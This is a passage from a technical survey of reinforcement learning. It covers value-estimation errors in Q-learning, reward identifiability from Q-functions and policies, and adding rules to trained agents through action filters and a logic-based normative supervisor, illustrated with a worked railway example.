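so the first table selects the action and the second supplies its value. An action that is overvalued by luck in one table is no more likely than any other to be overvalued in the other. In the example, the second table would on average give the true value of the chosen action, so the average falls from 9.275 to 8.775. This is now too low, because the first table sometimes selects the worse action. Hasselt showed that underestimates of this kind can happen.

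### How large the errors are in practice

In 2015, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested how much this bias matters in deep networks. They trained deep Q-networks on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames each, and compared the predicted values with the discounted rewards that the best resulting policies earned. The networks overestimated these rewards in all 49 games. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the predicted values began to rise sharply.

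Double DQN instead selects the action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. With otherwise identical settings, it raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's. Overestimation is not always harmful, though. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, and the original DQN played Pong optimally with values that were slightly too high.

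Ten years later, Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 games and found that it still overestimated values in all but one, Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. Double DQN's target network is an older copy of its current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues' method trains two Q-functions that supply each other's targets. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and beat Double DQN's scores in 47. When they gave the two Q-functions entirely separate networks, the values were often too low and the overall improvement in scores was smaller.

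Measurements from 2026 show similar errors elsewhere:

- *QSIM* (2026) compared predicted values with actual returns in simulated StarCraft battles. For QMIX, a common method for training teams of agents, the overestimate built up substantially during training.
- *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined real robots that a person could take over from. In the stretches of poor behaviour before the person stepped in, an existing method's values exceeded the returns by 0.019 to 0.114 on average across five tasks. Those returns include the person's rescue, so the robot's own prospects may have been worse.
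- *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) tested tasks with many actions. Double Q-learning and one related method gave values that were too low, while the other existing methods gave values that were too high.

Nearly all of these figures describe actions that agents took. In the tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, agents acted at random on only 0.1% of steps, so the averages contain almost no information about actions the agents did not choose.

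The combination lock is an exception because its true values are known for every action. Xu and colleagues averaged the error over the right and the wrong action in every state, using data that covered both equally. As the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. Eight times as many errors of the same size would multiply the total by about 3 if they were independent, or by 8 if they all had the same sign, so the errors at individual steps must also have grown.

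*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) tries to limit this build-up by comparing values that are many steps apart. The railway trip with two waits had a return of 7.29, so the optimal value of "short" cannot be lower than that. The method penalises estimates that break such inequalities. When outcomes are random, the inequalities hold only on average, so applying the penalty to single episodes introduces its own bias.

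### When values diverge

Learned values can also grow without limit when an agent combines three things that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad: function approximation (states share parameters instead of having separate table entries), bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data from behaviour that differs from the policy whose values the agent is learning). Deep Q-networks combine all three, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that divergence can occur in a tiny problem without any neural network.

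van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with an example from 1997. Two states share a single parameter w, so that the first has the value w and the second has 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Moving its value towards the target raises w, which raises the target even more. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times as large as it was at the start.

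Updates to the second state, which mostly leads back to itself, pull w back down, but only half as strongly. The values therefore shrink only if the agent updates the second state more than twice as often as the first. An agent that learns from its own current behaviour does this automatically because it spends more time in the second state, but one that learns from someone else's data may not.

The same paper tested 336 versions of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Plain Q-learning produced values above this limit in 61% of runs. The share was 94% with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets. Double Q-learning with a target network exceeded the limit in about 10% of runs. Values often rose above a million and later returned to a plausible size, but no run diverged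 to infinity.

Runs with impossible values usually played worse, but some agents with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, which suggests that the ranking of their actions was roughly intact. A designer could still use such a Q-function to find which action ranks next, but not to compare its values with a fixed threshold or add them to values from another source.

### Actions missing from the data

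If an action never appears in the data, its value in a table stays where it started. A neural network instead generalises from other states and actions, and its estimate may be far off. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They added that a rare action can have a poor estimate even when it is in the data, because training weights each action by how often it occurs.

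Suppose that the railway agent learns from a fixed record in which every trip takes the short route and crosses at once, and that every table entry starts at 20. The value of crossing falls to 10, which is correct, but "wait" stays at 20 because the record never includes it. The target for "short" uses the higher of these two values, so "short" settles at 18, twice its true value. "Long" also never appears in the record and stays at 20, so the greedy policy takes it. If the agent could act, it would try the long route and learn that it is worth only 8.1, but it can't correct the estimate from the fixed record.

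Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this is on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on three fixed or borrowed sets of data:

| Data | How another DDPG agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps of its training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions |
| Concurrent | Its training, with less noise, while the second agent learned from the same transitions |
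| Imitation | A million steps by the fully trained agent |

In the first two cases the new agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, even when both learned from identical transitions. With the expert's data it failed to learn at all, because it soon preferred actions the expert had never taken. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three cases. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari, where existing methods trained on one policy's data performed worse than that policy.

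They address this by considering only actions that resemble those in the data. In the railway record, this leaves "cross" as the only action at M, so "short" gets its correct value of 9. They proved that, when nothing is random, a policy's values can be free of this error for every possible reward function only if the policy stays within the recorded transitions. This makes it hard to add a rule such as one that forbids crossing, because the record contains no other action at M.

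The most direct evidence on seldom-taken actions comes from Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. One agent played, and the other learned from the same transitions in the same order without playing. The two agents otherwise differed only in their random starting weights. The passive agents generally played much worse.

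The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent valued most, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the action with the highest value differed between the networks in more than 75% of states on average. Some of these differences were probably harmless, because the choice of action hardly matters in many Atari states, but the passive agents' poor scores suggest that many were harmful.

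In another experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy further on the original's play. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. This happened even when it was trained by regression on actual returns, so bootstrapping could not have been the root cause, although bootstrapping did make overestimates larger. The copy's values were accurate for common actions but poor for rare ones, and a greedy policy chooses the wrong action whenever a rare one is overestimated enough to look best.

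The passive agent did substantially better when 10–20% of its training data came from its own actions, and at 50% the difference disappeared. When an agent overvalues an action, it tries the action and learns what it is really worth, but it won't correct a value that is too low unless it happens to explore that action. The actions that an ordinary agent has rejected may therefore well be better than their values suggest.

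This correction stops when training ends. If a rule added later makes the trained agent choose an overvalued action, the agent will choose it every time it returns to that state, because bad results no longer lower the action's value.

Offline methods often guard against overvaluing unfamiliar actions by lowering their estimated values. Conservative Q-learning, for example, penalises high values for actions that the policy proposes but the data does not support. *RankQ* (2026) warns that nothing limits how far this penalty can lower values, so long training can cause large drops. On three Hopper datasets, *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) found that conservative Q-learning's average predictions were 62 to 143 below the true returns. Low values for unfamiliar actions keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, which is useful until a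 rule forbids that behaviour. The values of the remaining actions may then reflect how rare they were in the data more than how good they are.

### Consequences far in the future

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value contains little information about distant events if the discount factor is low. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, when γ = 0.9, compared with about 0.37 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, an accident with a 1,000-point penalty, 100 steps after the action that caused it, lowers that action's value by only about 0.027, which ordinary estimation errors can easily hide.

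With γ = 0.99, the same fading takes about 1,000 steps. Nagarajan and colleagues had to cut some test games off after 27,000 steps, so they filled in the missing rewards with the network's estimate for the last state. For over 98% of the steps in such a game, the discount reduced the weight of that estimate to less than 0.005.

A designer can raise γ to make distant consequences count. For robot tasks of up to 5,000 steps, Xu and colleagues used γ = 0.9999, so a reward 5,000 steps away keeps 61% of its weight. But they note that the discount limits how far errors can accumulate, to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

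A higher γ also narrows the gaps between actions that differ only in how soon they bring a reward. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 9.9 and the long one about 9.8. The gap has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.1, so a much smaller error can reverse the order of the two routes.

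## How much of the reward can be recovered from a Q-function or a policy?

A designer who wants to add a rule to a trained agent could combine the rule with the original reward and work out the best behaviour again. But the reward code may be lost, or another company may have trained the agent and kept the code. The designer then has to infer the reward from the Q-function or the policy.

### Reversing the Bellman equation

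A Q-value is the expected reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the second part leaves the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This is the inverse Bellman operator. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove that, for a fixed policy, it pairs each Q-function with exactly one reward function of states and actions. If the Q-function is optimal, V(s') is the highest Q-value in the next state. In the railway example, the calculation recovers every reward:

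| State and action | Q-value | Discounted value of next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, short | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| S, long | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |
| M, cross | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| M, wait | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| A, continue | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| B, continue | 10 | 0 | 10 |

To recover the rewards, the designer needs the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the Q-function contains neither. A designer who wrongly believed that "short" leads to A would calculate its reward as 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and one who used a discount factor of 0.99 would get 9 − 9.9 = −0.9. The designer couldn't detect the second mistake from the Q-function, because an agent trained on the wrong rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 would have the same Q-values.

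The designer also has to know which policy the Q-values describe. For the agent that tosses a coin at M, the value of "short" is 8.18 and the value of M is 9.09, which gives the correct reward of 0. A designer who mistook these for optimal Q-values would use the highest Q-value at M, which is 10, and get a reward of −0.82.

Without a model of the environment, the designer can use logged transitions to average V(s') over the states that followed each action. This works only for actions that appear in the log.

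Small errors in the Q-values can cause large errors in the recovered reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, so every state has a value of 100. If the estimate for one state is 1% too high and the estimate for the next state is 1% too low, the recovered reward is 101 − 0.99 × 99, or about 3, instead of 1. Errors for rarely taken actions are often much larger than 1%.

Hejna and Sadigh use the operator to learn from human preferences without a reward network. Other preference-learning methods often train a reward network, one or two critics and an actor. Their method instead adjusts the Q-function until the rewards it implies match people's choices between pairs of behaviours. On robot-control benchmarks with real human feedback, it was competitive with methods that model the reward with large transformer networks.

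### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far, the reward has depended only on the state and the action, but it can also depend on where the action leads. Suppose that crossing at M ends safely half the time and in a near miss half the time, and that both outcomes end the episode. One designer gives 10 for either outcome. Another gives 30 for a safe crossing and −10 for a near miss. The average reward is 10 in both cases, so Q(M, cross) is also 10, and the second designer's penalty can't be recovered from the Q-function.

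Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It covers any change that preserves

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

for every state and action. They prove that a Q-function determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and no further. This holds for the optimal Q-function and for the Q-function of any given policy. The proof is the inverse Bellman step: the Q-function fixes these averages, and the averages fix the Q-function.

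If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, so the Q-function determines the reward exactly. If the reward depends only on the state, even the state values of a known policy are enough to determine it.

Records of whole episodes can supply some of the reward information that a Q-function lacks. In the near-miss example, a log that includes each episode's total reward would list 30 and −10 (discounted for the trip to M) separately. Skalse and colleagues show that Q-values and episode returns leave different ambiguities about the reward, so a designer who has both can narrow it down further than with either alone.

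### Potential shaping

In potential shaping, a designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. States that end the episode have a potential of 0. Over a whole episode, the additions and subtractions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Every policy's value from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the new Q-values are

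$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose M has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0. "Short" enters M, so its reward rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. "Cross" leaves M, so its reward falls by 2. "Wait" starts and ends in M, so its reward changes by 1.8 − 2 = −0.2.

| State and action | Old reward | New reward | Old Q-value | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, short | 0 | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |
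| S, long | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| M, cross | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| M, wait | 0 | −0.2 | 9 | 7 |

A and B are unchanged. Crossing is still better than waiting by 1, and "short" is still better than "long" by 0.9, so the greedy policy is the same. A designer who has only the greedy policy cannot tell the two sets of rewards apart, but one who has the Q-functions can, because the inverse Bellman step gives 10 for crossing in one case and 8 in the other.

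Shaping also leaves the best response to the new rule unchanged. When crossing is forbidden, an agent at M can only wait. Waiting forever is worth 0 with the original rewards, so "short" is worth 0. With the shaped rewards, waiting forever is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2, and "short" is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The long route is better by 8.1 in both cases, so a designer who recovers the reward only up to potential shaping can still find the best plan under this rule.

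### What the probabilities in a policy reveal

Some policies choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for better actions. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where a larger β makes the choice less random. With β = 1, the Q-values of 10 and 9 at M give a 73% chance of crossing and a 27% chance of waiting. The shaped values of 8 and 7 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two Q-values.

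The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities gives this difference, which here is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that softmax policies determine the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. This holds both for policies based on ordinary Q-values and for maximum-entropy policies, which are optimal for an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices random.

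*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that could have produced a given maximum-entropy policy. Leaving out its time index, and with the bonus at its standard size, the formula is

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s').$$

The function ν can be anything. If it is the agent's true value function, including future bonuses, the formula gives the original reward. If ν is 0 everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy.

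Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this log-policy reward is more useful than it looks. The maximum-entropy policy for the railway example has these probabilities:

| State and action | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| S, short | 0.784 | −0.243 |
| S, long | 0.216 | −1.534 |
| M, cross | 0.648 | −0.434 |
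| M, wait | 0.352 | −1.043 |
| A or B, continue | 1 | 0 |

With the logarithms as rewards, taking the short route and crossing at once is worth −0.243 − 0.9 × 0.434 = −0.634. The long route is worth −1.534, which is 0.9 less. Taking "short" and then waiting forever is worth about −9.63, which is 8.1 less than the long route. Both differences are the same as with the original rewards. A designer who has this policy, the transitions and the discount factor can therefore work out that the long route is best once the rule forbids crossing, without knowing that the goal is worth 10.

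Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies if the transitions and discount factor stay the same. It also correctly predicts how the agent would behave if it planned again with some actions removed.

The result is limited in practice because the recovered differences are in units of the agent's randomness. Doubling all the rewards and the bonus would give the same policy, so a designer can't recover the scale of the rewards from the policy alone. The designer can remove an action without knowing the scale, but to add a penalty of 5, they have to know how 5 compares with the value of reaching the goal.

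Recovering the reward from a policy also requires the designer to assume the right kind of policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for both kinds of softmax policy, the recovered reward still ranks all policies correctly if the designer misjudges only the amount of randomness. No other error is guaranteed to preserve this ranking. A PPO network's probabilities depend partly on when training stopped, so they may not match either kind.

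If the designer can only watch the agent, it is also hard to estimate the probabilities of rare actions. With β = 10, the difference of 1 at M makes crossing about 22,000 times as likely as waiting, so the agent would have to visit M thousands of times before the designer could estimate how often it waits.

### What an optimal policy reveals

An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit it. A reward R′ fits if there is a function Ψ, which acts as the new optimal value function, such that

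$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr) \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and no others.

Very different rewards can have the same optimal policy. In the railway example, let x be the reward for continuing from B to the goal, with the other rewards unchanged. The long route is then worth 0.81x and the short route 9. The short route is best whenever x is below about 11.1, so the optimal policy is the same whether x is 10 or −1,000.

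Under the rule against crossing, the best choice depends on x. If x is 10, the agent should take the long route, but if x is −1,000, it should take "short" and wait at M forever. A designer who has only the optimal policy cannot tell which choice is better. Skalse and Abate prove that in every task except those with one state and two actions, some rewards share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

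Even this much information depends on assuming that the policy has some chance of taking every optimal action. If an action the agent never takes could be equally good, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any policy. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour, and not its full policy, learns even less. An agent that always takes the short route never visits A or B, so its behaviour shows only that the rewards there do not make the long route better.

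### Why a trained-in penalty cannot be separated out

Suppose a designer had known about the rule from the start and trained the agent with a penalty of 5 for crossing at M. Crossing then earns 10 − 5 = 5. The Q-values are 5 for "cross", 4.5 for "wait", 4.5 for "short" and 8.1 for "long", so the agent takes the long route.

The inverse Bellman step correctly gives a reward of 5 for crossing. But a second designer could have trained an agent with no rule and a reward of 5 for crossing, because they valued that way of reaching the goal less. The two agents would have identical Q-values and policies. Any other split that totals 5, such as 105 − 100, would give the same result.

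The difference matters if someone later repeals the rule. For the first agent, crossing should then earn 10, so the short route is worth 9 and becomes the best choice. For the second, crossing should still earn 5, so the long route remains best. The designer cannot work out from the Q-function which case applies, because training used only the sum.

The same applies to exceptions. If a new rule permits crossing in an emergency, the designer has to know the penalty to remove it in those cases only. A designer who recorded the penalty can add it back and solve the task again. A designer who didn't might guess its size from the reward of 10 at B, but this assumes that reaching the goal is worth the same by either route. Keeping the parts of the reward separate inside the agent requires learning a separate value for each from the start.

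### What happens when the environment or the discount changes

A locked gate at M, unlike the rule against crossing, would change the environment, and a reward recovered from the old environment may then be useless. Suppose "cross" now leaves the agent at M. The designer has recovered a reward of 10 for crossing, but every crossing in training reached the goal, so the designer can't tell whether the 10 was for attempting to cross or for reaching the goal. If it was for the attempt, the agent can now earn it at every step, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it was for reaching the goal, the attempt earns nothing.

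Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reward function, any two environments that differ only in their transition probabilities, and any choice of target reward for each state and action. There is always another reward function that gives the same Q-function in the first environment, but whose average over next states in the second equals the target wherever the transition probabilities differ. For those states and actions, the Q-function from the first environment therefore doesn't constrain the average reward in the second.

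Two reward functions with the same average reward in training can have very different averages after even a small change in probabilities. Suppose that in training, crossing was safe 90% of the time and ended in a near miss 10% of the time, with an average reward of 10. The chance of a near miss then rises to 11%. If both outcomes have a reward of 10, the average stays at 10. But if a safe crossing has a reward of 1,110 and a near miss has a reward of −9,890, the average was also 10 in training but falls to −100.

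Such rewards are implausible, and a designer who can rule them out is in a better position than the theorem implies. For example, if all rewards lie between −100 and 100, moving 1% of the probability from one outcome to another can change the average by at most 2. The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, an accurate Q-function determines it exactly, and the designer can use that reward with new transitions.

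A policy does not provide this protection, because potential shaping remains possible. Skalse and Abate prove that this prevents any guarantee when the discount factor changes, even slightly, except in tasks where actions have no effect on what happens next. In the railway example, the original and shaped rewards are interchangeable at γ = 0.9 but lead to different behaviour at γ = 0.99. With the original rewards, the short route is then worth 9.9 and the long one about 9.80, so the short route is best. With the shaped rewards, the short route is worth only 1.8 + 0.99 × 8 = 9.72, so the agent would switch to the long one.

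### Extra information that narrows down the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that economists have long worked on the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice", and proves that the two fields' standard models are equivalent. To infer rewards, economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Van der Laan and colleagues note that it can be reasonable to give an "outside option", such as declining every offer, a reward of 0.

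Suppose the designer knows that waiting at M earns 0. The maximum-entropy policy waits with a probability of 0.352. The value of M then has to satisfy

$$V(M) = 0 + 0.9\,V(M) - \log 0.352,$$

which gives about 10.43. The reward for crossing is this value plus the logarithm of 0.648, which comes to 10. One known reward and two probabilities are enough to recover the other reward at M.

The calculated reward is correct only if the anchor is correct. A designer who wrongly assumed that waiting earns −0.2 would calculate a reward of 8 for crossing, which is the shaped reward from earlier. The calculation also amplifies errors in the probabilities. Estimating the chance of waiting as 0.33, for example, would give a reward of about 10.7 for crossing.

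Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to work without anchors. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from a learning agent's, and builds the classifier from two parts, one for the reward and one for the potential. Kang shows that when transitions are deterministic, even a perfectly trained classifier recovers only the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, which the designer could have estimated directly. The reward can be separated from the potential only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training converges exactly.

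Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for a reward with few non-zero entries or with a simple matrix structure. In the railway example, the original reward has two non-zero entries and the shaped one has four, so choosing the reward with fewer entries would correctly rule out the shaped one. But a reward of 10 for crossing, 8.1 for choosing "long" at S, and zero at B also has two non-zero entries and produces the same behaviour.

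Watching the agent in a second environment can rule out more candidates. Suppose builders divert the short path so that "short" also leads to A. With the original rewards, the two actions at S are equally good, so a maximum-entropy agent would choose each half the time. With the shaped rewards, "short" earns an extra 1.8, so the agent would choose it 86% of the time. A designer who sees an even split can reject the shaped rewards.

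A second environment helps more when it differs more from the first. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. For each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form such a space. The first principal angle between two of these spaces is always zero, so the second is used to measure how much they differ. The larger the second angle, the better a reward learned from experts in both environments works in a new one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a related proof that observing behaviour in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer, even if the exact reward remains unknown.

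*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to observe. Diverse environments allow broad transfer, and when environments are very similar, a reward learned in one is guaranteed to work in the others. The second finding is compatible with the near-miss example, where a 1% change was enough to ruin a reward, because the angles measure only the ambiguity from potential shaping, and the example involves moving reward between possible next states.

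*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping is also the main ambiguity when states and actions are continuous. Otherwise, the rewards can differ only in situations that the expert has no chance of reaching. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games, where a player's best policy depends on what the other player does. One pair of policies is often not enough to recover a player's exact reward, so the goal is instead to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

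Adding a rule may not require the exact reward. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) recovered a reward from driving demonstrations that did not follow certain constraints, then learned a new Q-function that considered only permitted actions. In a simulator, the agent changed lanes competently after training on the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations. The paper claims to recover the true reward, but adding the same number to every reward in a state leaves that state's equations satisfied, so the potential is still undetermined. This ambiguity does not affect which permitted behaviour is best if the transitions and discount factor stay the same.

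### What a deployed agent retains

The recoverable information depends on what the developer kept after training. The following table assumes accurate values and a designer who knows the transitions and the discount factor:

| What remains | What the designer can recover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full Q-function | The average reward for every action in every state | How the reward varies with the next state, and how much of it was a penalty |
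| Maximum-entropy policy and its value function | The same, if the size of the randomness bonus is known | The same |
| Maximum-entropy policy alone | The ranking of all policies, including those that avoid a forbidden action | Also the potential and the scale of the rewards |
| Table of best actions | The optimal policy for the original task | Also how good any other policy is |

A deep Q-network belongs in the first row because the agent needs its Q-values to act. Soft actor-critic trains both a maximum-entropy policy and a Q-function. If the developer deletes the Q-function to save space, the agent moves from the first row to the third, though its behaviour doesn't change.

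PPO agents are harder to place in the table because their critics usually estimate state values, and their policies need not be maximum-entropy policies. From the state values and the policy, a designer can recover only the average reward in each state. For the coin-tossing agent at M, this is 9.09 − 0.9 × ½ × 9.09 = 5, the average of 10 for crossing and 0 for waiting. The designer cannot tell from the critic which action earned the 10. If the developer has also discarded the critic, and the policy almost always takes the same action in a given state, the agent is close to the case in the last row.

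A replay memory can be more useful than any of these because it usually stores the reward for each transition. The designer can read the rewards directly for the transitions the agent experienced and see how they varied with the next state. But if the memory stores only the total reward for each step, the designer still can't separate out a penalty included in it.

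## What happens when forbidden actions are filtered out of a trained policy?

The simplest way to add a rule to a trained agent is to leave its policy unchanged and use an action filter. At each step, the filter removes the actions that break the rule, and the agent takes the highest-valued action that remains. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the filter sets those of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. The designer only needs a way to tell which actions the rule forbids, and doesn't need to retrain the agent or model the environment.

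Filtering prevents the railway agent from ever reaching its goal. The rule forbids nothing at S, so the agent compares 9 for "short" with 8.1 for "long" and takes "short". At M, the filter removes "cross" and leaves only "wait", so the agent stays at M indefinitely. Its return is 0, although the rule allowed the long route, which was worth 8.1.

The filter works in the sense that the agent never crosses. But the agent had already made its mistake at S, where it chose "short" because of a value of 9 that depended on the crossing. A policy with some randomness does slightly better. The maximum-entropy policy from the previous section takes the long route 21.6% of the time and gets stuck otherwise, so its average return is 0.216 × 8.1, or about 1.75.

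The filtered agent might stay in M even if it had a permitted way out. Suppose an underpass leads from M to the goal in three steps, with the same reward of 10. Entering it is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. But waiting keeps its old value of 9, because before filtering the agent would have crossed one step later. The filtered agent therefore waits forever and never takes the underpass.

### Old values as upper bounds

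Let C(s) be the set of permitted actions in state s, and suppose it always contains at least one action. The best values the agent can achieve under the rule satisfy the Bellman optimality equation with a smaller choice of next actions:

$$Q^*_C(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in C(s')} Q^*_C(s',a')\Bigr).$$

These values can never exceed the old ones. Every plan that obeys the rule was available before the rule existed, with the same transitions and rewards, so the best of those plans can't be better than the best plan overall.

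The equation gives a more formal proof. Substituting the old values Q* into the right-hand side produces values no higher than Q*, because a maximum over some of the actions is at most the maximum over all of them. Lowering values on the right never raises those on the left, so the values never rise as the substitution is repeated with each new set. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, they converge to the values under the rule, which are therefore no higher than Q*.

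In the example, the value of waiting at M falls from 9 to 8.1, then 7.29, and eventually to 0. The value of "short" also falls to 8.1 in the first round, tying it with "long", and to 7.29 in the second. Two rounds are enough to correct the choice at S, but each round uses the transitions, which a filter does not have.

| State and action | Old value | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| S, short | 9 | 0 |
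| S, long | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| M, wait | 9 | 0 |
| A, continue | 9 | 9 |
| B, continue | 10 | 10 |

A designer can't tell from the old values which of them will fall, or how far. But each old value is an upper bound on the new one, so it can still rule some actions out. If the designer knows that the long route obeys the rule and is worth 8.1, any alternative with an old value below 8.1 is certainly worse. "Short" has an old value of 9, so the bound can't show whether it is better or worse than the long route.

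The proof also requires optimal values. For the agent that tosses a coin at M, "short" is worth about 8.18. A rule against waiting would raise that value to 9 by forcing the agent to cross at once. The bound applies only to exact values, and a learned estimate for a rarely taken action may be too low to be an upper bound.

### When filtering loses nothing

Filtering is still optimal if the permitted action with the highest old value has an optimal continuation that the rule also permits. The agent can then follow that continuation, so the action keeps its old value. Every other permitted action is worth at most its own old value, which was no higher. The same reasoning applies at each later step, provided that the agent breaks ties in favour of a permitted continuation.

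"Short" fails this test because its optimal continuation is to cross. If the designer had instead banned entering M, the filter would remove "short" at S and leave "long", whose continuation through A and B is permitted. The agent would then earn 8.1, the most possible without crossing. Both rules are meant to prevent crossing, but only the ban on entering M applies where the agent still has a good alternative.

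An agent can fail the test and still do as well as possible. If the reward at B were −1,000, as in the previous section, the filtered agent would take "short" and wait forever, which would be the best permitted plan.

### The normative supervisor

Checking an action against "do not cross at M" is trivial, but many norms are harder to check because they have exceptions, priorities or contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another norm has been broken. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that uses a theorem prover to work out what the norms require in each state. The paper tests the filter on Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a larger "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. The added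 norm was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

The supervisor is a separate module between the part of the agent that identifies the current state and the part that chooses an action. At each step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves (north, south, east, west and stop). A translator turns these into logical facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2,3)" and "a scared ghost is at (2,4)".

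A second translator turns the norms into rules. "Do not eat ghosts" doesn't mention compass directions, so the researchers add constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or one step from that cell. The supervisor treats any move that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation, because ghosts' moves can't be predicted. It can then derive a ban on moving north from the ban on eating ghosts and the ghost's position. It generates new location rules at every step, which proved faster than giving the prover all of them at once.

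The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which most conclusions hold only if there is no stronger reason against them. The language has strict rules, which have no exceptions, defeasible rules, which can be overridden, and "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. A designer can also rank rules that conflict. The theorem prover, SPINdle, can prove that a move is forbidden only if an applicable rule forbids it and every contrary rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

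The supervisor discards each move that SPINdle proves forbidden. If a move is obligatory, only that move remains. The remaining moves form the compliant set, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value.

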